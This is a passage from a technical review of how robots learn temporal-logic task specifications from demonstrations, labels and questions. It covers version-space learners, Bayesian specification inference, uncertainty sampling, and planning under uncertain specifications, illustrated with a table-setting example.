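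These figures also compare well with L*, which took 22 labels and two equivalence queries to learn the lenient plate-and-bowl rule. That rule can be written as F bowl → (¬bowl U plate), which has size 6. Roy and Huang's learner took an average of 18.6 labels and no equivalence queries for free-trace targets of this size, but it was helped by a size limit, which L* does not have.

The order of the rivals barely affected the number of questions under the exhaustive rule, but it mattered a lot under the top-3 rule. Every failure happened because the first three rivals were all equivalent to the hypothesis, or at least gave the learner nothing to ask, while rivals further down the list still differed from it. Putting the closest rivals first makes this likely, because the closest formulas are often the same rule written differently. In the environments, where many more formulas are equivalent,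 the exhaustive rule discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run. Discarding them requires no questions, so stopping early saved the teacher at most 2.5 questions on average on free traces and 3.8 in the environments. Some of that saving came from runs that stopped at the wrong formula.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) also supports choosing questions that eliminate many candidates whatever the answer. This strategy gave a better balance between the number of rounds and computing time than choosing questions at random or using the predicted probabilities of their answers.

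### Random tests of the final formula

After the learner stops, it can test its formula on new random traces, much as Angluin proposed. If the formula passes 60 tests, its error is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Roy and Huang applied these tests to the formulas that the top-3 rule had produced.

On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. Each wrong formula that passed the tests disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random executions, so the guarantee held. But these executions came from an agent that chose its actions at random. A robot trying to satisfy its formula could easily end up in the rare executions where the formula is wrong. In these environments, comparing all the rivals is much safer than stopping early and relying on random tests.

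### Hints from the teacher

The learner can't determine from a label why an execution is wrong, so Roy and Huang let it ask for hints at two levels. At level 1, the teacher identifies the kind of problem: something unwanted happens, something is missing, the order is wrong, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or not often enough. At level 2, the teacher names the events involved. For the delivery robot, the hint "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" becomes the formula G(pickup → F deliver). This formula is only part of the rule because it allows a second pickup before the delivery, but in one run it reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

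The learner can use hints for ranking or pruning. When ranking, it first compares the rival formulas that resemble the hint. When pruning, it searches only among formulas that match the hint, and widens the search only if none of them fits the labels.

With a simulated teacher and the exhaustive rule, correct hints had the following effects:

| Use of hints | Labels, free traces | Labels, environments |
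|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Level 1, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Level 1, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 |

Pruning with level 1 hints saved 10% of the labels on free traces and 16% in the environments. Level 2 hints gave similar savings on the targets that had them. Ranking saved almost no labels under the exhaustive rule, but it raised the top-3 rule's successes from 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs.

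When the learner used wrong hints for ranking, it still found every target, and the average number of labels changed by at most 3%. Success fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them for pruning, even under the exhaustive rule, because the search can stop at a formula that matches the hint and fits the labels but isn't the target.

Some of these failures would not matter in practice. In one case the target was GF a, the wrong hint was F a, and the learner returned FG a. On finite traces, GF a and FG a both require a to be true at the last step, and they differ only on the empty trace.

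The hints that save questions are therefore also the ones that can do damage. In the experiments the hints were already formulas, but a person would give them in words that need translating. Roy and Huang suggest using a language model to translate them but did not test this. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models produce well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often don't mean what the person meant. The survey found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Until translation improves, it seems safer to use translated hints only for ranking, or to have the person confirm them first.

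### How large a rule the learner can find

The number of formulas grows very quickly with the size limit. With a limit of 8, Roy and Huang's learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about 8 seconds per run. With a limit of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The learner has to store smaller formulas, even those that don't fit the labels, because it builds the larger ones from them.

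Candidate 1 from the table-setting example, G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), has size 9, while the largest target in the experiments had size 7. The experiments set the size limit one above the target's size, but a learner would not normally know the target's size. If memory use grew by the same factor again, a limit of 10 would take about 17 gigabytes. More kinds of dishes would also make the list longer, since each adds two building blocks, the proposition and its negation.

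A SAT solver can search for candidates one at a time instead of storing them all. With a limit of 9, this used only 0.6 gigabytes of memory, but two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. All eight had already found a formula equivalent to the target. They spent the rest of the time ruling out other candidates, because the solver can represent the same formula in many ways and has to exclude each representation separately.

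### Distinguishing traces in front of real people

Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong labels to future work. The closest evidence is in Prasad, Austen and colleagues' *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. In their tool, PICK, a person describes a rule in words and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then shows the person pairs of examples chosen to separate these versions, and the person accepts each example, rejects it, or marks it as unsure.

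In the LTL test, 50 crowdworkers judged sequences of coloured lights, which required no knowledge of LTL. One of the three rules was that the red light is on in exactly one state. Prasad and colleagues took the candidate formulas from the earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues instead of asking a language model for them. People with LTL training had written these formulas for the same rules, and the correct formula for each rule was among them.

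The crowdworkers ended up with the correct formula in 56% of cases, while the trained participants in the earlier studies wrote a correct one in 43% and 44%. That is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favors the crowdworkers, because choosing from a list that contains the right answer is easier than writing it from scratch. The crowdworkers were also clearly better on only one of the three rules, the one about the red light being on exactly once.

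Participants who found the correct formula judged a median of 8 traces when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven, and 14 when there were nine. If every answer had been correct and every trace had split the remaining candidates evenly, 2, 3 and 4 would have been enough. Much of the difference is deliberate, because PICK removes a candidate only after two judgments against it and, in this study, also required at least four in favour before selecting one. In early trials with text patterns, a single judgment against a candidate removed it, and many people eliminated every candidate, including the correct one when there was one. Roy and Huang's learner has no such protection, so one mistaken label can permanently remove the correct rule.

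Prasad and colleagues also doubt that mathematically optimal questions help much when people make mistakes. In their example of a pattern for dates, 10-10-2012 may be an excellent way to separate two candidates, but it doesn't show the person which number is the day and which is the month. The date 22-04-2012 may separate fewer candidates, but it makes the order obvious.

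## Keeping a belief over specifications and asking about the most doubtful execution

A belief is a probability distribution over the candidate formulas. It can rank them, and it can make a formula very unlikely without ruling it out. A version space treats all remaining formulas equally and permanently removes any formula that an answer contradicts.

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) showed how to compute such a belief from demonstrations, using a method they call Bayesian specification inference. Shah and colleagues made the method interactive in a 2020 study, the source of candidates 1 and 2. Their robot performs an execution it is unsure about, asks whether the execution was acceptable, and updates its belief.

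### The template

Every candidate is a list of clauses joined by "and". There are three kinds:

- Global clauses require something to hold throughout, as in G ¬fork.
- Eventual clauses require a subtask to be completed at some point, as in F bowl.
- Ordering clauses forbid one subtask until another is complete, as in ¬bowl U plate.

Eventual and ordering clauses can also have conditions. For example, a rule may require placing the bowl only if the meal includes soup. The learner knows the propositions, the subtasks and the conditions in advance, and has to work out which clauses belong to the rule.

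The template makes long rules manageable. In the 2018 dinner-table experiment, the true rule had 12 clauses. One kept people's wrists away from a centrepiece, eight required the pieces that the meal called for, and three required the dinner plate to be placed before the small plate and both before the bowl. That formula has size 60 by Roy and Huang's count, while their learner already used gigabytes of memory with formula size limited to 9. But the delivery robot's rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) doesn't fit the template, so this learner could never find it.

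Eight pieces still allow about 200 million combinations of clauses, even when the ordering clauses must form separate chains. The learner therefore approximates the belief by keeping 10,000 samples from a random walk through the formulas, which reaches probable formulas more often. On simulated tasks in 2018, this took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

### How a demonstration changes the belief

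The learner starts with prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem. For two candidate rules, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the demonstration under the first rule divided by its probability under the second.

The true likelihood depends on the teacher's habits and on what is physically possible in the kitchen, and the learner knows neither. Shah and colleagues use a substitute that depends only on the number of clauses. A rule with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false clauses, and they treat all the patterns as equally likely. Only one pattern has every clause true, so a fraction 1/2^N of all traces is acceptable. If there are M traces in total and the teacher picks an acceptable one at random, the probability of any particular acceptable trace is

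1 / (M / 2^N) = 2^N / M.

M cancels when we compare two candidates that both accept the demonstration, which leaves a ratio of 2^N₁ / 2^N₂. Each extra clause that the demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the likelihood. This is a version of cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's size principle, under which the more restrictive of two hypotheses that fit the data has the higher likelihood.

Candidate 1 has three clauses (no fork, a bowl, and the plate first) and candidate 2 has only the first two. In the example from the 2020 paper, their prior probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Each demonstration of "plate, bowl" doubles the odds of candidate 1:

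| Demonstrations | Odds of candidate 1 to candidate 2 | Probability of candidate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 : 7 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 6 : 7 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12 : 7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 24 : 7 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 96 : 7 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3,072 : 7 | 0.998 |

After ten demonstrations, the learner is almost certain that the plate must come first. The doubling is based on the assumption that a teacher with candidate 2 in mind would break the plate-first clause half the time, and so would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of following it ten times in a row. But if the teacher just starts with the plate out of habit, the model wrongly counts that one habit as ten independent pieces of evidence.

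Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, giving the same high value to every formula that accepts the demonstration and the same low value to every formula that rejects it. With this likelihood, candidate 2 would stay at 0.7 however often the teacher demonstrated "plate, bowl". This likelihood did worse in a simulation where the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, because it kept favouring simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but left out part of the rule.

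### Weaknesses of counting clauses

Counting clauses is a crude measure of strictness because it treats the clauses as independent. A formula that puts three pieces in a fixed order needs three ordering clauses, one for each pair, so the model's estimate is that 1 in 8 executions complies. The correct figure for random orders is 1 in 6. With five pieces, the estimate is 1 in 1,024 and the correct figure is 1 in 120. Counting clauses therefore exaggerates the evidence for long fixed sequences.

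*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) measures a rule's strictness by how often random actions would satisfy it in the environment. In the kitchen where the plates are stacked on top of the bowls, random actions satisfy candidates 1 and 2 equally often. A demonstration of "plate, bowl" therefore doesn't change the odds, which is correct because the teacher had no choice about the order. Counting clauses would still double the odds of candidate 1. However, the learner needs a model of the environment to calculate how often random actions succeed.

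In the dinner-table experiment, where six people gave 71 demonstrations between them, the learner did pick up a habit with one prior for the ordering clauses. That prior arranges the subtasks in branching trees, and the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations had an extra clause requiring the fork to go down before the spoon. The learner found the true rule with a prior that arranges the subtasks in separate chains.

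Four of the 71 demonstrations broke that clause. The model gives such exceptions a small probability, ε, which Shah and colleagues set so that one violation would offset four compliant demonstrations. Four violations therefore offset only 16 of the 67 compliant demonstrations, so the most probable rule kept the clause and rejected four executions that people had performed as examples of how to set the table.

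The model can learn that order doesn't matter if the demonstrator varies it. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the 2018 paper, simulated an agent that could visit five points in any order. After ten demonstrations, the true rule was the most probable under both priors.

### Learning from rejected executions

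The extended version also handles executions that the teacher has labeled unacceptable. The likelihood follows from the same argument. If a fraction 1/2^N of the M traces is acceptable, the number of unacceptable traces is M(1 − 1/2^N). A random unacceptable trace therefore has probability

1 / (M(1 − 1/2^N)) = 2^N / (M(2^N − 1)).

For a trace that both candidates reject, the likelihood ratio is

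2^N₁ (2^N₂ − 1) / (2^N₂ (2^N₁ − 1)).

(Shah and colleagues give the same ratio in the 2020 paper, but by mistake the left side of their equation describes the trace as acceptable.)

For candidates 1 and 2, the ratio is (8 × 3) / (4 × 7) = 6/7, so if the teacher rejects "plate, fork, bowl", the odds shift slightly towards candidate 2. This happens because candidate 2, the looser one, rejects fewer traces, so each trace it rejects is a little more likely to turn up. The effect almost disappears in longer formulas. With 13 clauses against 12, the ratio is 0.9999.

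A rejection is much more informative when the candidates disagree about the trace. If the teacher rejects "bowl", which candidate 2 accepts, candidate 2's probability drops almost to zero. It stays above zero, so later answers could raise it again if this rejection was a mistake.

Sometimes an expert can provide only labels. Shah and colleagues applied the method to simulated air-combat exercises with up to 36 aircraft, where nobody had written down the rule for a successful mission but a commander could say whether each objective had been achieved. Shah's research statement, *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, reports that the system learned from 25 labeled examples and agreed with the commander more than 95% of the time, while widely used methods for classifying sequences did little better than chance.

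### Choosing an execution to ask about

To decide what to ask, the robot first calculates how likely the teacher is to accept an execution. This is the total probability of all the candidates that accept it. In the plate-and-bowl example, only one kind of execution is in doubt:

| Execution | No demonstrations | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate, bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bowl | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
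| anything with a fork | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot asks about the execution whose probability of acceptance is closest to 0.5, a strategy known as uncertainty sampling. It doesn't have to list every execution to find it:

1. Build one automaton that tracks all the candidates at once by formula progression. (The robot uses the same automaton for planning.)
2. Find the end states, in which every candidate is satisfied, violated or reduced to a prohibition such as G ¬fork that only has to go on holding. A candidate in the last group counts as satisfied.
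3. Choose the end state whose probability of acceptance is closest to 0.5.
4. Give the robot a reward of 1 for reaching that state, 0 for any state on a path towards it, and −1 for any other state. Standard reinforcement learning then works out which actions to take.

In the example, candidate 1 is violated in the chosen end state, and candidate 2 requires only that no fork appears. Placing the plate or the fork would take the robot off the path to that state and lose it a point, so it puts the bowl on the empty table and asks for a verdict.

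The formula for step 3 considers every end state of the automaton, including any the environment prevents the robot from reaching. This didn't matter in the experiments, where the robot could choose any object or destination at any time. With the plates stacked on the bowls, though, the robot would set itself an impossible goal.

Roy and Huang's even-split strategy is similar, but it counts candidates and ignores their probabilities. Suppose there are 100 candidates and one of them has a probability of 0.5. A trace that only this candidate accepts would be a poor question under the even-split strategy, since it splits the candidates 1 to 99, but the best possible question under uncertainty sampling.

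How well the robot chooses its questions depends on how accurate its belief is. After ten demonstrations of "plate, bowl", the estimated chance that the teacher would accept a bowl on its own is 0.002. With only two candidate specifications, the robot would still ask about the bowl, because every other execution has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. With many candidates, it would ask about other executions first and might never ask the one question that could correct its mistake. It therefore seems better to start asking early, as the robots in the 2020 study did after two demonstrations.

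### Uncertainty sampling and information gain

Another common strategy is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce the uncertainty about the rule the most. If p is the probability of a "yes", the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The expected information gain is H(p) minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner already knew the rule. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the rule determines the answer, so no uncertainty would remain. The gain is then H(p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so both strategies choose the same question.

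Uncertainty sampling and maximizing expected information gain can select different executions when some are harder to judge than others. Suppose the robot's belief is split 50–50 over the label of a long execution that the teacher can't follow and would label by guessing, and 70–30 over the label of a short one that the teacher would judge correctly. Uncertainty sampling selects the long execution, from which the robot would learn nothing. Maximizing information gain selects the short one, which has an expected gain of 0.88 bits.

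Information gain can also compare different kinds of input, such as a label and a new demonstration. The form of uncertainty sampling used here can't, because a demonstration has many possible outcomes and no single probability of a "yes". *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah's (2021) doctoral thesis, lets the robot decide whether to request a demonstration or an assessment, and compares several measures of how informative each would be. With that choice, the robot could still converge on the true rule when the teacher did not pick demonstrations for their teaching value.

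The way the robot learns from answers also doesn't match the way it chooses questions. Shah and colleagues use the same likelihoods for the robot's own executions as for the teacher's demonstrations. If the robot performed "plate, bowl" and the teacher approved, the odds of candidate 1 would double, even though both candidates had predicted a "yes" with certainty and the answer should have changed nothing. The size principle makes sense when a teacher picks an execution because it is acceptable, but here the robot picked it. Asking about doubtful executions only reduces the problem, because every "yes" still favours the strictest of the candidates that predicted it. A likelihood based only on whether each candidate predicted the teacher's label would avoid this.

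### Simulated teachers

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. The tasks involved visiting up to five waypoints, sometimes in a required order, and avoiding up to five threats. In every run, the learner started with two correct demonstrations. It then received between one and six further executions in one of three ways:

- Active: the robot performed the execution it was most unsure about and a simulated teacher labeled it.
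- Random: the robot chose its actions at random and the simulated teacher labeled the result.
- Demonstrations only: the teacher gave further correct demonstrations.

The researchers did 200 runs for each number of further executions, with a new target formula in each run. They measured how uncertain the final belief was and how similar it was to the target. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either one. A belief's similarity to the target is the average similarity of its candidate formulas, weighted by their probabilities.

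Active questions and extra demonstrations reduced the uncertainty by about the same amount, and random executions reduced it more slowly. But the beliefs formed from active questions were closer to the target, and the gap grew with the number of executions. Learners given only demonstrations often assigned high probability to the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led these learners to overly strict formulas, as in the table of odds above.

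In an earlier pilot, Shah and Shah also tried a simpler way to choose questions, based only on variations on the most probable formula. It left the learner more uncertain than either active questions or demonstrations did, which suggests that taking the whole belief into account helps.

Shah later reported that, in simulation, active learning had identified the true rule with near certainty after eight executions, while it was hard to do as well from 50 demonstrations alone. His research statement also describes newer experiments in which the best way to teach depended on the rule, and in which people taught better through demonstrations alone than a simulated teacher did. People may vary their demonstrations on purpose. If the order doesn't matter, for instance, a teacher might place the bowl first in the second demonstration. The simulations may therefore overstate how much asking questions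 helps a robot with a human teacher.

The experiments also favoured the method in other ways. The target formulas came from the priors developed for this kind of inference, so they always fitted the template. The simulated teacher never mislabelled an execution, and the learning method assumes that human teachers won't either.

### People teaching a real robot

In the same study, people taught a robot arm to set a table with a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. In task 1, all five had to go on the table. The dinner plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl, but the fork and knife could go down at any point. In task 2, the dinner plate had to go down before the bowl, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

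Eighteen people took part in person, but hardware failures ended three sessions, leaving 15. The pandemic then forced the study online, where 12 more people gave demonstrations by commanding the robot over a video link. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three executions the robot chose. The robot then set the table three times as a test.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 (15 in person, 6 remote) | 6 (all remote) |
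| Robots that made no mistakes in the test | 21 | 6 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top formula differed by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Top formula differed by more | 3 | 2 |
| Median similarity to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The paper's introduction gives the overall similarity as 0.86, which it describes as an average, while the results section gives a median of 0.83.

These figures make the results look better than they are, because formulas that differ in an important clause can still share most of the others. Suppose the correct rule is candidate 2 and the robot has seen "plate, bowl" twice. It gives a probability of 0.63 to candidate 1, which is wrong but shares two of its three clauses with the correct rule. The similarity is 0.37 + 0.63 × 2/3 = 0.79, slightly above the median for task 2.

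All 27 robots set the table correctly, even though 11 of them ranked a wrong formula first. One reason is that a formula with unnecessary clauses still leads to correct executions. In task 2, a robot that wrongly believed the fork was compulsory would always put one out, and no participant would have reason to object. The test could therefore detect a missing requirement but not an unnecessary one. To detect unnecessary requirements, the researchers could have taken the fork away and checked whether the robot still set the rest of the table.

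Participants could therefore teach a robot to perform these tasks correctly with only five executions, at least under the test conditions. Still, 27 successes out of 27 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The study provides less evidence about whether the questions were responsible, because it had no comparison group that taught only through demonstrations.

### Approaches since then

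Some recent systems handle uncertainty without a belief over formulas. Roy and Huang's learner, for instance, requires no assumptions about how teachers choose their demonstrations.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with uncertainty about what happened in the demonstration. If a camera misses the plate, it may record "plate, bowl" as "other, bowl", which would wrongly count against candidate 1. Their method treats each recording as a group of possible traces that differ from it in a few values, and looks for the smallest formula consistent with at least one trace in every group. In their tests, the resulting formulas were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods.

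Preferring small formulas has almost the opposite effect to the size principle. If all the demonstrations are "plate, bowl", a learner that picks the shortest formula chooses candidate 2 over candidate 1, while Bayesian specification inference gives candidate 1 more probability with each repetition.

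## Acting while the specification is still uncertain

A robot may have to lay the table when several candidate rules are still possible and nobody is around to answer questions. It could follow the most probable rule, but there may be an execution that every candidate accepts. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah and colleagues show how to plan with the whole belief over the candidate formulas instead of a single formula.

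### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A formula either accepts a finished execution or rejects it, but there is no standard meaning of satisfying a belief. Shah and colleagues propose four. Let r(e, φ) be 1 if execution e satisfies formula φ and −1 if it doesn't, and let P(φ) be the probability of φ. The robot looks for the execution with the highest score under one of these criteria:

- Most likely: r(e, φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula.
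- Maximum coverage: Σ r(e, φ), which counts formulas and ignores their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: Σ P(φ) · r(e, φ), which weights each formula by its probability.
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas, taken in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the accepted risk of failure.

They recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the belief comes from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computing time if a few formulas have most of the probability.

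If the candidates that accept an execution have a total probability of p, the execution's minimum regret score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The robot therefore chooses the execution that the teacher is most likely to accept.

Minimum regret is easily confused with minimax regret, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses for planning with a partly known reward function. In minimax regret, a plan's regret is how much less it scores than the best plan for the true reward function, and the robot picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that the plate must go down before the bowl and 20% sure that the bowl must go down before the plate. Under minimum regret, the robot follows the first rule. Under minimax regret, the two orders are equally bad, since either could be wrong and lose 2 points (−1 instead of 1). Tossing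 a coin would be better than either, because its expected regret is 1 whichever rule is correct.

### How the criteria change behaviour

In one of the paper's simulations, an agent starts in the middle of a small map with a threat in one corner and waypoints W0, W1 and W2 in the others. All three candidate rules forbid the threat. They require a visit to W0 (probability 0.4), W1 (0.25) or W2 (0.35), and none of them forbids visiting the other waypoints too. The scores work out as follows, with δ = 0.3 for the chance-constrained criterion:

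| Waypoints visited | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| W0 and W2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the most likely criterion, the trained agent always visited W0 but did not reliably visit W1 or W2, because the one rule it followed did not require it to. That rule had only a 40% chance of being right. Maximum coverage and minimum regret made the agent visit all three. The chance constraint excluded the rule about W1 because the other two rules already had a total probability of 0.75, so the agent always visited W0 and W2 but not necessarily W1.

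The criteria differ more sharply when no execution can satisfy every candidate. In another example, a rule with probability 0.8 requires a visit to W2, while two rules with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 forbid it and require a visit to one of the other waypoints. Maximum coverage counts rules without weighing their probabilities, so it satisfies the two improbable rules and has an 80% chance of failure. This makes some sense if the rules are the wishes of three experts, but not if they are guesses about what one person wants. A learner could also change the result by listing the same rule twice in different words.

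The chance constraint doesn't always keep the risk below δ either. With δ = 0.1, the robot has to consider the rules with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15, but it can't satisfy both. The best it can do is follow the first, which leaves a 20% chance of failure.

### Turning the belief into a planning problem

All four criteria judge a complete history. To make standard reinforcement learning possible, Shah and colleagues compile the belief into a reward machine:

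1. Put all the candidate formulas in a list. This list is the start state.
2. For each combination of propositions that could hold next, update every formula in the list by formula progression. Each new list is a new state.
3. Repeat this from every new state until no new lists appear.
4. Mark a state as terminal if every formula in its list is satisfied or violated. As before, a formula reduced to a prohibition counts as satisfied.
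5. Calculate the reward of each terminal state with the chosen criterion. All other states have a reward of 0.
6. Combine the machine with the environment, so that a state consists of a list of formulas and a physical situation.

Candidate 1 can take four forms as the execution unfolds and candidate 2 can take three, which makes 12 combinations. Only five of them can actually occur. No execution satisfies candidate 1 while violating candidate 2, for instance. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the minimum regret criterion, the states are:

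| What remains of candidate 1 | What remains of candidate 2 | How the robot gets there | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| candidate 1 | candidate 2 | start | 0 |
| candidate 2 | candidate 2 | plate | 0 |
| G ¬fork | G ¬fork | plate, then bowl | 1.0 |
| violated | G ¬fork | bowl before any plate | 0.4 |
| violated | violated | fork | −1.0 |

The reward of 0.4 is 0.7 − 0.3, since candidate 2 accepts that execution and candidate 1 rejects it. A robot that maximises its reward puts down the plate, then the bowl, and stops.

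The compiled rewards give an unfinished execution 0, whereas under the original criterion it counts as violating every formula that still requires something. This difference can matter when the candidates conflict. If three rules are equally probable and the robot can satisfy only one, the best terminal reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot would score higher by never finishing the task.

The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, because n formulas with m states each have up to mⁿ combinations. In practice, formulas learned from the same demonstrations share many clauses, so most combinations are impossible. Building the machine outward from the start state avoids storing the impossible ones.

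The machine also speeds up learning. A physical action's effect doesn't depend on which formulas remain, so after the robot has moved a plate once, it can work out what that move would have been worth in every state of the machine. In the dinner-table task, a learner that did this improved faster, and its results varied less between training runs.

### Setting the dinner table

In that task, the robot had to place all eight pieces, keeping the two plates and the bowl in order. Shah and colleagues used the belief that Bayesian specification inference had produced from 30 demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain one available. It contained 25 formulas, and the true rule was only the fourth most probable.

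The most probable formula alone needs a machine with 193 states. Twenty-five formulas of that size could in theory need about 10⁵⁷ states, but the machine for the whole belief had 3,025. Combining those with the 256 possible sets of pieces already on the table gives 774,400 states. In the simulated environment, each attempt to place a piece had an 80% chance of success.

The researchers trained a policy for each of four settings and ran it 20,000 times in simulation:

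| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so a robot following it got that order wrong about half the time. Each policy also ran 20 times on a real robot arm. The one based on that formula broke the rule in 8 runs, and the other three never did.

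The minimum regret policy was cautious at the expense of variety, using fewer than a third of the 6,720 orders that the true rule allows. The most likely policy used more than 6,720 because many of its orders were wrong. Having fewer orders to choose from is a problem when something unexpected happens, such as a fork going missing. If one candidate rule requires the fork before the spoon, a robot that tries to satisfy every candidate can't place the spoon until someone finds the fork, even if the household doesn't care which comes first.

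The policy for δ = 0.3 used only the three most probable formulas. The true rule was not among them, yet the policy broke it in only 13 of 20,000 runs. Together, the three formulas must have contained the necessary ordering constraints. A cautious robot can therefore succeed without having the right rule on its list, as long as each requirement appears in some candidate it considers. If no candidate includes a requirement, none of the four criteria will make the robot respect it.

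Keeping only three or four formulas also produced a much smaller machine and more than twice as many orders as minimum regret, with a few more violations. That looks like a good trade-off for this belief, but with a different belief, the omitted formulas might include the only one with a vital constraint.

### Newer planners and other kinds of uncertainty

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) plan from a single learned automaton whose transitions have probabilities. Their example is an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. Learning starts from known safety rules, so the automaton never accepts unsafe behaviour. The fish may swim anywhere, so the planner treats the environment as an opponent. It guarantees that the robot will complete the learned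 task, and computes the best available compromises between following the demonstrators' preferences and saving resources such as energy.

The probabilities in this automaton reflect how often demonstrators did something, not how likely a rule is to be correct. The robot therefore can't use them to tell which rules are still in doubt, as it could with a belief over formulas.

Two other recent methods assume that the rule is known. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the robot has a belief over the current state of one reward machine, because its sensors may misread what has happened. For example, it may know that the plate must come first but not whether the plate is already on the table. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about what the robot's actions will do, including uncertainty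 that can't be expressed as probabilities. Asking the teacher about the rule would not help with either problem.

### What a question is worth

In the interactive study by Shah and colleagues, the robot asks for a verdict if a teacher is available and otherwise plans with its current belief. But asking takes up the teacher's time, so the robot also needs to judge whether the answer would improve what it does next.

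The most that any answer could be worth is the expected value of perfect information. This is the expected reward if the robot knew the rule before acting, minus the expected reward of the best execution it could choose now:

Σ P(φ) · maxₑ r(e, φ) − maxₑ Σ P(φ) · r(e, φ).

If the robot could satisfy each candidate on its own, the first part equals 1. The second part is the minimum regret score, 2p − 1, where p is the highest acceptance probability of any execution. The difference, 2(1 − p), is also the expected regret of acting now. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) bases its model of when speakers ask clarifying questions on this equality. In that sense, Shah and colleagues' criterion minimises expected regret rather than worst-case regret.

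The table applies this to the examples so far and adds the uncertainty of each belief in bits:

| Situation | Uncertainty | Best expected reward now | If the rule were known | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three waypoints (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) | 1.56 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Candidates 1 and 2 (0.3, 0.7) | 0.88 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The same, with no clean plates | 0.88 bits | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
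| Conflicting orders (0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 bits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A question is worth most under the least uncertain belief. In the first two situations, one execution satisfies every candidate, so an answer could only give the robot more executions to choose from. That choice has some value if actions reduce the reward. If each visit to a waypoint subtracts 0.1, visiting all three leaves a reward of 0.7, while a robot that knew the rule would make one visit and keep 0.9. A question would then be worth up to 0.2.

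Being free to ask is worth even more when the safe execution is impossible. With no clean plates, the robot can put out the bowl without asking, for an expected reward of 0.4. If it asks first, there is a 70% chance that it learns the bowl is fine and gets 1. Otherwise it leaves the task unfinished and gets 0, so the expected reward is 0.7.

These values are for a single dinner, but an answer about the rule remains useful for later dinners. For a robot that sets the table every evening for a month, knowing which of the two conflicting orders is right could be worth 30 × 0.4 = 12, if it would otherwise repeat its best guess all month without anyone telling it that the guess was wrong.

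### Deciding whether to ask

Most questions don't reveal the whole rule. The robot values a question by working out how well it could act after each possible answer, then averaging the results by the probability of each answer. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The robot asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

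*CATWAY* (2026) proves a version of this rule for robots that receive spoken or written instructions, assuming the robot's probabilities are correct. This assumption is hard to meet because identical demonstrations can make a robot overconfident. If the robot gives one order a probability of 0.998 when a better estimate would be 0.8, it will value a question at 0.004 instead of 0.4 and almost never ask.

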